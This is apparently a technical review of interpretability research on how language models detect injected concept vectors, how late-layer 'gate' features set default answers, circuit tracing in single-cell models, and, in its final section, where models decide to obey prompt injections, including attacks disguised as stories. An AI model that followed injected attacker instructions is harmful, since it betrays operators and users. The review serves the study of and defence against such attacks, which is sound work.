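Lindsey (2026) designed the task for Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", researchers record the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for unrelated words. Macar and colleagues did this at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, 60% of the way through the model. During the test, they multiplied the vector by four and added it to the residual stream at the same layer.

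The test prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the response.

Across 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 38.2% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Detection rates varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials ("Garlic" in all of them) and never detected 63 others, including "Silk". In some of the missed trials, the injected vector still clearly influenced the response. With "Irony" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then said it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke.

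The false-alarm rate is zero only for certain prompts. The researchers' prompts numbered the trials 1 to 10, but calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples. Asking "Notice anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment also produced more false alarms and fewer detections. The model's default answer therefore depends on the wording of the question, as it might in the vulnerability task.

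### From the injected vector to the answer

Macar and colleagues first tested which layers affect detection. In runs with an injection, they replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average over runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45, at 73% depth, had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when the researchers copied it from an injected run into a clean one. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

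They then used transcoders to split each MLP after the injection layer into about 262,000 features. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the margin towards "No" at the last position of the prompt, and called the top 200 *gates*. The gates are between layer 45 and the last layer, 61. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate responds just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "say no". Another responds before phrases such as "look no further".

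Many gates are most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls as researchers add a concept vector with increasing strength, and also as they subtract it with increasing strength. A plot of this activity against injection strength, with negative values for subtraction, forms an inverted V that peaks at zero.

A single feature cannot produce this shape by reading the injected vector directly. A transcoder feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is too low. As the injection strength s changes, the injected vector's contribution to this sum changes in a straight line. The feature's activity can therefore rise with s or fall with s, but it cannot peak in the middle. Some earlier features have to transform the signal first. The simplest arrangement uses two of them, one for each direction:

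carrier A = max(0, s)

carrier B = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, g − k × carrier A − k × carrier B) = max(0, g − k|s|)

Here g is the gate's activity without an injection, and k is how strongly each carrier suppresses the gate. Carrier A responds only to addition and carrier B only to subtraction, so together they respond to a disturbance in either direction.

To find features that could play this role, Macar and colleagues looked for ones whose activity rises with injection strength, correlates with the model's reports and tends to suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands qualified, and they named these features *evidence carriers*. The carriers are most concentrated in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some are specific to a topic. For example, a feature for geological terms responds when the injected concept is "Granite", and one for astronomy responds to "Constellations". Others,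 including features that usually mark interjections in informal writing, respond to several concepts.

The inverted V could have a simpler source, which is that Gemma rescales the residual stream before each MLP. Because of this rescaling, a large injected vector shrinks every other signal in the stream, whichever way the vector points. A gate that reads some unrelated "No" signal would then lose activity in both directions, even without carriers. Rescaling probably contributes a little, but two findings suggest that it isn't the main cause. The size of a concept vector hardly predicts whether the model detects it, and the inverted V is much weaker in the base model (Gemma3-27B before any training as an assistant), which rescales its stream in the same way.

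### Resetting the gates and the carriers

In these experiments, "ablating" a feature means resetting it to the value it has without an injection. Gates are most active without an injection, so ablating a gate turns it back up. This explains the main result, that ablating gates makes the model answer "No" more often even though gates promote "No".

The table gives the results of the main interventions. Clean runs have no injected concept, so every detection in them is a false alarm.

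| Intervention | Run | Detection before | Detection after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace layer-45 MLP output with its no-injection average | Injected | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the top gates to no-injection values | Injected | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Reset 441,000 carriers to no-injection values | Injected | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy gate values from injected runs | Clean | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Copy carrier values from injected runs | Clean | 0% | about 10.5% |

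Resetting fewer than 200 gates removes about three quarters of the detections. Resetting 441,000 carriers, about 7% of all the transcoder features after the injection, removes slightly fewer. No small group of carriers has much effect, so the evidence is spread across a very large number of them.

Macar and colleagues also tested the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes". Resetting them in injected runs changed detection very little, and copying their injected values into clean runs produced almost no false alarms. These results make the features a good comparison group for the gates and suggest that the model answers "Yes" mainly because "No" has lost its support.

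To test the link between the two stages, the researchers measured the activity of the highest-ranked gate for six concepts. With an injection at the usual strength, its activity was between about 1,700 and 2,300. Resetting all of the gate's carriers roughly doubled its activity, to between 3,800 and 5,950, while resetting features with only weak connections to the gate made almost no difference. The researchers had selected the carriers because resetting them raised the gate's activity the most, which guaranteed the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect also appeared for "Monuments", a concept the model never detected.

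Copying the carriers' injected values into a clean run caused fewer than half as many false alarms as copying the gates' own values. This fits the account badly, because if carriers did all of the suppressing, copying their values should switch off the gates and cause about as many false alarms. Much of the gates' suppression probably comes from somewhere else, perhaps from the injected vector itself, from attention, or from the parts of MLP outputs that transcoders miss.

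### The circuit under the five tests

The evidence for *convergence* is strong. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers suppress the same gates. The researchers repeated the analysis for two more gates, in layers 45 and 50, and found partly overlapping sets of carriers for each. Signals about geology and astronomy are also clearly not copies of each other.

*Added computation* also has good support, and the best evidence for it doesn't depend on transcoders. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. If the injected vector affected the margin through a plain sum, reversing the vector would reverse its effect, so at most one direction could push the model towards "Yes". Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2%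 for concepts that it usually missed.

It is less clear where this extra computation happens. In the two-carrier example, the carriers do the nonlinear computation, because each one does not respond to the opposite of its own direction. The gate only adds up their outputs and stops at zero. The circuit as a whole therefore does far more than sum its input, the injected vector, but the gates may do little more than pass on the carriers' combined output. Activating groups of carriers separately and then together would show whether the gates do more than that.

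The gates are only a partial *bottleneck*. Resetting them leaves 10.1% detection, and copying their injected values into clean runs yields at most 25.1%, compared with 39.5% for a real injection. The gates are much more concentrated than the carriers, but control is still spread over about 200 features in up to 17 layers, and no single component determines detection. Removing the layer-45 MLP alone eliminates a bit more than a third of detections. The highest-ranked gate has a correlation of only −0.228 with detection, so its activity explains about 5% of the variation between concepts.

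The ablation's design helps establish *specificity*. The intervention reduces the difference between injected and clean runs. It cannot work by pushing all trials equally towards "No", because resetting a gate to its no-injection value changes nothing in a clean run, where the gate already has that value. It also leaves a related ability mostly intact, since the model can still often name the injected concept when researchers make it start its response with "Yes".

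*Commitment* has the weakest support. Some gates are in the very last layers, so the push towards "No" can keep changing until the model answers. Results from larger models suggest that late layers can also work against a detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the task on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and applied the logit lens to trials in which the models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Late layers then brought it back down. The middle layers evidently held evidence that didn't reach the answer, though the late layers may not have reversed a verdict, since a higher ratio doesn't mean that "yes" was ever ahead.

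### How training produces the default

The base version of Gemma3-27B reports an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether there is one or not. Its hit rate is close to that of the finished model, but its false-alarm rate is 42.3%. Replacing MLP outputs in the base model one layer at a time reveals no layer with a special role. The weaker inverted V in the base model could partly be an artefact, because the researchers used transcoders trained on the finished model. The layer-by-layer test does not use transcoders, and its result is consistent with theirs.

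Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, to find out which stage makes the difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good responses, OLMo still had a high false-alarm rate, 11.5 percentage points above its hit rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, false alarms fell to about zero and the hit rate was 9.8 points above the false-alarm rate.

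The researchers then repeated this stage themselves under different conditions, using 5,000 pairs of responses:

| Training of OLMo after supervised fine-tuning | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferred response chosen at random | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

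The contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter much more than the subject of the data. Training on any single category, such as code, mathematics or multilingual text, gave a positive result, so the model doesn't need examples about its own internal states. It is unknown why a general preference for better responses should produce this circuit. The effect was much smaller in Gemma, where DPO on the base model gave a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished version.

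The model's trained default for reporting an injection is stricter than its internal evidence requires. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the MLP output in layer 29 on every trial, with or without an injection. This raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 held-out concepts without causing any false alarms. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it carried no information about whether there was an injection. The model must therefore already have had usable evidence for many of the concepts it denied detecting. Removing the model's refusal direction also greatly raises detection, and the gates keep their inverted V.

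### Detecting a thought without naming it

A component that pools evidence from many directions doesn't preserve which direction the evidence came from. If the gates work this way, the model needs another mechanism to name the concept, and several results suggest that it has one.

Naming the injected concept is easier than detecting the injection, since adding a "bread" vector near the end of the network should make the model output "bread". Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by making the model begin its response with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model named the concept correctly more often as they moved the injection to later layers, whereas detection was best with injections in the middle layers. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, but reduced detection by about three quarters. Resetting the carriers reduced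 naming more, to 38.3%, which makes sense if many of them represent specific topics.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same gap between detection and identification in the larger models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. When it named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

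Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen3-235B began to respond. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. The correct word also tended to appear later in a response than a wrong guess. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly first and arrives at the concept afterwards, partly because the continuing injection makes it talk about that concept.

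### Whether the reports reflect detection

A rival explanation is that any injected vector makes a model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions it would otherwise answer "No". In 2025, Victor Godet found signs of this in Mistral-22B. According to Macar and colleagues, injection shifted the scores for "Yes" and "No" by similar amounts whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether 1 + 1 = 3. The absence of false alarms in clean runs doesn't rule this out, because under this explanation, extra "Yes" answers would appear only after an injection.

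Macar and colleagues argue against the version of the account in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "Yes". Their candidate for this direction was the difference between the average vector of the concepts the model usually detected and that of the concepts it usually missed. Giving detected concepts the value of a missed concept along this direction reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except this direction reduced it to 44.4%, so a single direction carries only part of the signal. The pairs of concepts that the model detected in both directions and the "Yes" features that had no effect also count against this version.

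The gates respond to negation in ordinary text, so suppressing them could make the model less inclined to say "No" to many questions. This possibility is harder to rule out than a stronger tendency to say "Yes". Lederman and Mahowald tested for it in their two models. On 20 plain questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, injection rarely produced a wrong "Yes". The results differed when they kept the experiment's framing but changed what the researcher claimed to be doing. At one setting, Qwen3-235B reported that it could feel its hands in 29% of trials. It also answered "Yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

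These rates were lower than the rate for real injected thoughts at the same layers. However, Lederman and Mahowald chose those layers partly because the models gave few false reports about other models there, so the comparison somewhat favours detection. The effect probably combines real detection with a general loss of resistance to strange claims about the experiment. Measuring the gates in Gemma3-27B while it answers the question about the cow would show whether the same circuit is responsible for both.

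Another possible explanation is that the model is responding to how improbable the text looks. A "bread" vector in its stream makes it predict text about bread, so a prompt that doesn't mention bread looks improbable, and the model might infer that someone has interfered. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald tested this by showing the model a transcript of the experiment with another AI model and asking whether that model had received an injection. If the model relied on improbable text, it should report injections in the other model as often as in itself. At some early layers it reported them in itself much more often, which Lederman and Mahowald took as evidence of more direct access to its internal state.

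They have since lost confidence in that reading. The question about another model used a much longer prompt, and the model's detection rate was also low when they asked it about itself with a similarly long prompt. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained. The text-based account therefore explains some of the reports, but it is still unclear how many.

In Lindsey's original experiments, Claude models could often repeat a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated concept injected while they read it. This is some evidence that models can distinguish the injected vector from the text, and it counts against the idea that the vector simply overwrites the text. The text may still play a part in detection, because a model can copy a sentence correctly and still assign it a low probability.

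In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection. As *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises it, models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulated input, so the models may be detecting anomalies in general instead of observing themselves. This affects whether "introspection" is the right word much more than whether late layers combine signals, since a general anomaly detector would also have to combine them.

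### Rotation and attention in other models

Other models seem to detect injections differently. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected vectors. The best detected 95.5% of injections of concepts not in its training data, with no false alarms. They then examined Gemma 2 9B, injecting at layer 28 of 42, and found no gate.

Each injected vector gradually turns towards a direction that all concepts share. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0.2 at the injection to about 0.75 in the last layer, with no jump at any layer. A single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) predicted the final disturbance for new concepts with a similarity of 0.85. When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted disturbance directly to the last layer, the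 probability of a detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector there instead gave 0.326.

Macar and colleagues regard this gradual rotation as consistent with their circuit, and in both cases many different vectors end up having the same effect. But an affine map with a simple readout needs no threshold and no special late component, so it is much closer to the null model than to an integrator. The trained detector is also more selective. It rejected random vectors of the same size in 94% of trials and missed vectors that pointed too far from those in its training. Training a model specifically for detection may produce a simpler solution than general preference training does.

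In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise two of the tools behind the Gemma3-27B circuit, because transcoders only approximate a model's computation and a language model that judges free-form responses can make mistakes. In their own task, which avoids both, they inject a concept at one of ten marked positions in a prompt, or at none. They then read the model's choice between the ten labels and "none" from its scores for the first output token. They ran the task on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

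The three models picked the correct position out of ten in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for 100 test concepts drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. A general push towards "Yes" cannot explain the result, because it would not help a model choose among positions.

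Zou and colleagues found that groups of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, at roughly 40% to 65% of depth, control whether the model reports a position. One or two heads in a slightly later layer largely determine which position it reports. Resetting the middle-layer heads to their outputs from a run without injection suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the position. The middle-layer heads resemble a gate, but they are in attention rather than in MLPs, and in the middle of the network rather than near the end.

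The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. To name a position, the model has to move information from that position to where it answers, which only attention can do. In the Gemma3-27B experiments, the vector was apparently also present where the model answered, so MLPs there could respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues searched for these heads only in intermediate layers and did not study MLPs, so late MLP gates could exist in their models too. Even so, their results are a reason not to assume that the decision to report an anomaly always happens in late layers.

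### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Default answers that evidence has to switch off also appear in a more ordinary task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows enough to answer a question. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said that it had no record of such a person.

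The graphs contain "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress them, so the model can name a sport. As in Gemma3-27B, a default response stays in place until evidence removes it.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made it respond with words that suggest uncertainty.

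The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The case for an integrator is weaker here than in Gemma3-27B. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The features that suppress the default refusal all track much the same thing, whether the model recognises the subject. The experiments don't test whether several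 weak and different signs of familiarity, each insufficient alone, could together suppress the refusal.

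## Convergence of feature connections in a single-cell model

If a late feature collects many earlier signals, removing any one of them should change it, so a researcher can count the signals whose removal has an effect. Ihor Kendiukhov did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and concluded that earlier computations come together in its second-to-last layer. The count shows convergence on a few features, but it is much weaker evidence about the layer, because features in later layers had more sources that could affect them.

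Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active they are. It learns by restoring genes hidden from the list (*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*). In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied a version with 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and trained an SAE with 4,608 features on the residual stream after each layer. About 52% of the features matched an entry, such as DNA repair or RNA splicing, in at least one of five biology databases. These labels have some causal support. When Kendiukhov zeroed 50 well-labelled features in layer 11, one at a time, the scores of genes linked to the feature's label typically changed 2.36 times as much as those of other genes.

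### Building the graph

For the tracing study, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, chose the 30 features with the richest labels in each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15. This gave 120 source features. For each one, Kendiukhov ran the model on a cell, removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at its own layer, ran the remaining layers again, and recorded how every feature in every later layer changed. After repeating this on 200 cells from a human leukaemia cell line, Kendiukhov calculated an effect size for each pair of source and target:

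d = average change in the target / standard deviation of that change across cells

A pair counts as connected if |d| is above 0.5 and the target changes in the same direction in more than 70% of cells.

One layer-0 feature, labelled with the organisation of the Golgi apparatus (where cells package proteins), affected 8,028 features in later layers. The five features with the most incoming connections were all in layer 16, and each responded to 88 to 93 of the 120 sources. Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that layer 16 is a "convergent integration layer", which consolidates earlier results just before the output. The peer-reviewed version, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), keeps this interpretation.

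About 80% of the connections have a negative d, which means that the target loses activity when the source is removed. Kendiukhov calls these connections "inhibitory", which is confusing because the source normally supports the target. The evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B, by contrast, suppress their targets.

### Layer 16 had the most possible inputs

A source can only affect features in later layers, so the number of possible inputs depends on where the target is:

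| Layer of the target feature | Layers with sources before it | Possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 to 11 | 0, 5 | 60 |
| 12 to 15 | 0, 5, 11 | 90 |
| 16 and 17 | 0, 5, 11, 15 | 120 |

Kendiukhov ranked features by the number of sources they responded to, not by the share of possible sources. The leading feature, in layer 16, responded to 93 of 120 sources, or 78%. A layer-3 feature that responded to 24 of its 30 possible sources would have a higher share, 80%, but could never appear near the top of the list. A feature in layers 12 to 15 would have needed at least 88 of its 90 possible sources to reach the top five, so the top five almost had to come from the last two layers. The ranking allows a fair comparison only between layers 16 and 17, and layer 16 ranks higher.

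The high counts also apply to only a few features, not to the whole layer. The published version's statement that layer-16 features "generally" have 88 to 93 inputs can't be right. Layer 16 has 4,538 working features, so they would need about 400,000 connections, while the preprint's largest total for all layers together is about 165,000. In the preprint, a source in layer 0 has an average of 58 targets in layer 17, compared with 62 for layer 5, 145 for layer 11 and 336 for layer 15. That comes to about 18,000 connections, or roughly four inputs per layer-17 feature on average.

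The few features with around 90 inputs may simply react to almost any disturbance. The effect size d measures how consistent a change is across cells, not how large it is, so a tiny shift that is nearly the same in every cell gives a large d. Normalisation can also spread the effect of removing any feature to many later features.

A little evidence suggests that late features respond in this unspecific way. Kendiukhov studied cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Five of the 48 produced a feature response that matched the factor's known target genes in layer 11, but only one did in layer 17. These are small numbers, and removing random directions of the same size would be a much better test. If the layer-16 features also responded to those random removals, their many inputs would not be evidence that they collect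 biological signals.

The way the graph was stored may make the count depend even more on depth. The stored graph has 52,116 connections, fewer than 165,000, and the published version gives the Golgi feature 825 targets instead of 8,028. Kendiukhov explains that the larger counts include the same pair once for each later layer. This explanation is hard to follow because each layer has its own dictionary, and a target feature exists in only one of them.

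The numbers are better explained if the graph keeps at most 50 targets per source in each later layer. Such a cap would allow at most 55,500 connections in Geneformer and 31,500 in scGPT, a 12-layer single-cell model that Kendiukhov traced in the same way. The scGPT graph has 31,380. The best-connected source in the published version has 850 targets, which is exactly 50 in each of 17 later layers. If there was a cap, the maximum number of connections into a layer would rise from 1,500 (layers 1 to 5) to 6,000 (layers 16 and 17) purely because more sources come before the later layers.

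### Keeping the sources fixed

The preprint took 30 source features from each source layer, so a fairer comparison is how many features each source affects in the next layer. The average is 191 for sources in layer 5, 223 for layer 11 and 279 for layer 15. Sources in layer 0 affected about 200 to 215 features in each of the next five layers. Connections between neighbouring layers therefore seem to become somewhat denser near the end. Sources in layer 15 also affected more features two layers later (336) than one layer later, while the influence of the other sources had fallen by layer 17. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the model is consolidating information for its output, but a trend over two layers is weak evidence.

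A larger follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), suggests the opposite. Kendiukhov removed each of the 4,065 active features in layer 5 and measured the effects in layers 6, 11 and 17, so every target now had the same 4,065 possible inputs. The averages below are this report's own calculations, based on the number of working features in each layer.

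| Target layer | Connections from layer 5 | Average inputs per feature | Share of possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 694,646 | 152 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 443,381 | 96 | 2.4% |
| 17 | 255,823 | 56 | 1.4% |

With the sources held fixed, the number of inputs falls by almost two thirds between layer 6 and layer 17. One would expect this drop if the effect of removing one feature gradually gets diluted. The drop doesn't rule out a few unusual collectors in layer 16, which the follow-up did not measure.

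The follow-up also used only 20 cells per feature. With so few, a target whose true average change was zero would still pass the cut-off for d about 4% of the time, before the check that most cells change in the same direction. Many of the individual connections could therefore be due to chance. Chance alone shouldn't favour nearby layers, though, so the decline with depth is more believable than any single connection.

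The follow-up found that source features differ widely in how many features they affect. The median was 284, but 72 source features (1.8%) affected more than 1,000 each, and the top one, labelled with reducing gene expression, affected 2,138. Kendiukhov describes these hubs as bottlenecks through which information must flow, but the published counts imply that they account for only about 6% to 7% of all connections. They are also hubs because of their outgoing connections, so they spread a signal widely but don't necessarily collect signals from other features.

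Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no biological label, compared with 46% of all traced features, so hubs are no less likely to be labelled than other features. The first study chose its source features for their labels, so it would have missed many important ones.

scGPT gives no support for a late integration layer either. Its best-connected sources were in layer 4, where each affected an average of 198 features per later layer, compared with 154 for layer 0 and 149 for layer 8. Kendiukhov suggests that integration happens in the middle of that network. Yet scGPT is the model in which connections narrow towards the output. In the earlier SAE study, Kendiukhov counted how many features in a later layer tend to be active together with features in an earlier one. The share fell from 95.7% in layer 4 to 62.9% in layer 11. Geneformer showed no such narrowing. Unlike the attribution graph for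 Gemma-2-2B, which has to end at a single token position, these counts cover all gene positions, so the narrowing in scGPT needs some other explanation. Whatever it is, the two supposed signs of late integration, narrowing and a high number of inputs, appear in different models.

### Many inputs without a threshold or a decision

Even a perfectly normalised count of connections would only measure convergence. In the toy pure sum, every feature counts as an input to the margin. In the toy integrator, a text with only two suspicious features stays below the threshold, so removing either one changes nothing, and the count would show no inputs to the only component that integrates them.

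The count is not even clear evidence that signals meet at the target, because Kendiukhov measured the total effect of each removal, which includes every route through the layers in between. Suppose 90 sources all affect one feature in layer 12, and that feature alone affects a feature in layer 16. The layer-16 feature would have 90 inputs in the graph, although the signals had already combined in layer 12. A source can also affect a late feature directly through the residual stream. Separating these cases would require path patching.

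The 90 sources may also represent fewer than 90 different signals. Features in layers 0, 5, 11 and 15 can represent the same process at different stages, and the selection favoured well-studied housekeeping processes such as cell division and RNA processing. Kendiukhov checked the effect of this selection by tracing 20 randomly chosen sources, and the number of connections and their average strength stayed about the same. The choice of sources therefore probably did not create the dense graph, but this check does not measure how much the sources overlap.

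These experiments also don't test a yes-or-no decision. Geneformer predicts genes at many positions, so there is no default answer and no margin between two answers that could cross zero. The connections in the graph end at other features, so they don't show whether the five layer-16 features control the model's predictions. One could test this by removing those five and checking whether the predictions worsen more than when five random features are removed from the same layer. Testing for a decision would require a task with two answers, such as classifying a cell as healthy or diseased.

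### Removing three features together

The follow-up did test combinations, which is what the claim of added computation requires. Kendiukhov put together eight groups of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven groups shared a biological theme, such as cell division, and one combined DNA damage with cell division. Kendiukhov removed the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, then compared the joint effect on layer-17 features with the separate ones:

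ratio = |d for all three| / (|d for A| + |d for B| + |d for C|)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the effects add up. The average ratio was 0.59 for groups with a shared theme and 0.56 for the mixed group, compared with about 0.74 for pairs. Of the 5,000 measured effects on target features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 7 were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no gates that require several features at once.

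Neither conclusion follows. The effect size d is the average change divided by its spread, so d values don't add even when the changes do. Suppose three removals have independent effects that add and have the same spread. The average changes sum, but the spread grows by a factor of √3, so the ratio of the combined d to the sum of the separate d values is 1/√3, or 0.58. For pairs, it is 1/√2, or 0.71. Both are very close to what Kendiukhov found. Adding independent effects could therefore produce nearly all of the apparent redundancy, including its increase from pairs to groups of three. Comparing the average changes before dividing by their spread would settle this.

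Joint effects that really were smaller than the sum of the individual effects would not rule out gates either. When a target needs both A and B, removing both does no more damage than removing one. In the toy integrator with four features present, removing three lowers the margin no further than removing one, so the joint effect is one third of the sum. If A and B are backup copies, removing one does little damage unless the other is also gone. Such redundancy should have produced many joint effects larger than the sum, but Kendiukhov saw almost none.

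### Late features and cell maturity

The remaining experiment comes closest to testing whether late features control an outcome. Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, multiplied each feature's activity by five in immature cells, and checked whether the model's output became more like a mature cell's gene profile.

All three features from layer 17 pushed the output towards maturity in every cell. The five from layer 0 did so in 8% to 54% of cells, the two from layer 5 in 43% and 91%, and the four from layer 11 in 0% to 44%. Kendiukhov concludes that a feature's layer determines the direction of its effect, and that late layers drive cells towards maturity.

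However, layer 17 is the last layer. Amplifying a feature there adds a fixed direction to the vector just before the output step, so the effect should have the same sign in nearly every cell. The signal from an earlier feature passes through more layers, which can transform it differently in different cells. The perfect consistency in layer 17 may therefore reflect only its closeness to the output. The shifts were also tiny, between 0.001 and 0.0025 for the layer-17 features on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The largest shift towards maturity came from a feature in layer 5.

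## Compliance with prompt injections in five language models

A prompt injection is text an attacker puts into a language model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes direct injections, which appear in the user's message, from indirect ones, which appear in something the model reads while working, such as an email or web page.

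Whether a model complies with a prompt injection is a yes-or-no outcome, like whether it detects a flaw or an injected thought. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this outcome layer by layer in five models and found that control over it appears late, at what they call a "late-layer bottleneck". Changing a single vector there reversed about 90% of the replies in which their main test model had obeyed an attack. However, almost any transformer would show control arriving late at the position they patched, whatever the task. Their follow-up measurements also suggest that the layer with the strongest effect mostly passes on a signal from earlier layers.

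### Replacing the state of the last token

Wen and colleagues told each model to act as a customer service agent for a fictional company and answer only questions about its products. They tested each model with 300 queries, including blunt attacks, attacks disguised as a story or a plausible request, and ordinary questions. A reply counted as compliant if the model left its role to do what the attacker wanted, and as resistant if it refused. The researchers labeled the replies by keywords and checked the labels with another language model.

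The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. At each layer, Wen and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over runs in which the model resisted an attack. They then replaced the last-token vector at that layer in a complying run with this average and let the model write its reply. The flip rate is the share of complying runs that became resistant.

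In Qwen3-4B, the flip rate stayed low through layer 18, rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at layer 24, 67% of the way through the model. The peak was 90.5% or 91.7% (76 or 77 of 84 complying runs), depending on the version of the experiment.

A large enough disturbance can disrupt any reply, so the researchers also tried replacing the state at layer 24 with the average state for harmless questions, the average state for complying runs, or a random vector of matching size. Each of these flipped far fewer replies than the average state for resistant runs did.

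The complying and resistant runs still came from different prompts, so the averages could have carried over differences in content. Wen and colleagues therefore selected prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across several sampled replies. It resisted these 57% of the time. Replacing its state with the resistant average raised this rate to 93%, and using a resistant state matched for content raised it to 87%. The complying average left the rate almost unchanged, at 54%, and a random vector lowered it to 15%. Up to layer 16, no replacement changed the rate by more than nine percentage points.

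For these borderline prompts, at least, the late layers had not produced a firm yes or no. The model computes the last token's state before it samples the first token of its reply, so a given prompt produces the same state every time, whether the reply then obeys or refuses. That state set only the probability of each outcome, and the random sampling of words determined which one occurred.

Late layers also controlled compliance in the other models. The flip rate peaked at 85.5% in Qwen3-14B (70% depth) and at 77.1% in Phi-3-mini (63% depth), where the researchers added a vector instead of replacing the state. In Qwen3-32B the peak was much later, at 91% depth. No model showed a meaningful effect before 44% depth.

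### Why control over the last token comes late

Both ends of this curve are nearly fixed in advance. A chat prompt usually ends with the same formatting tokens whatever the user wrote, so before the first layer, the last token's vector is the same for every query and swapping it changes nothing. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the prompt, including the attack. If a researcher swaps the vector early, later layers can still bring in that information and restore the original answer. Swapping it just before the output always determines the next token's probabilities, so the swap must start to determine the answer somewhere in between.

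Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made a similar point in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which used this kind of experiment to study how GPT-2 XL completes factual sentences. They called the strong late effect at the last token "unsurprising". Their new finding was a strong earlier effect, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

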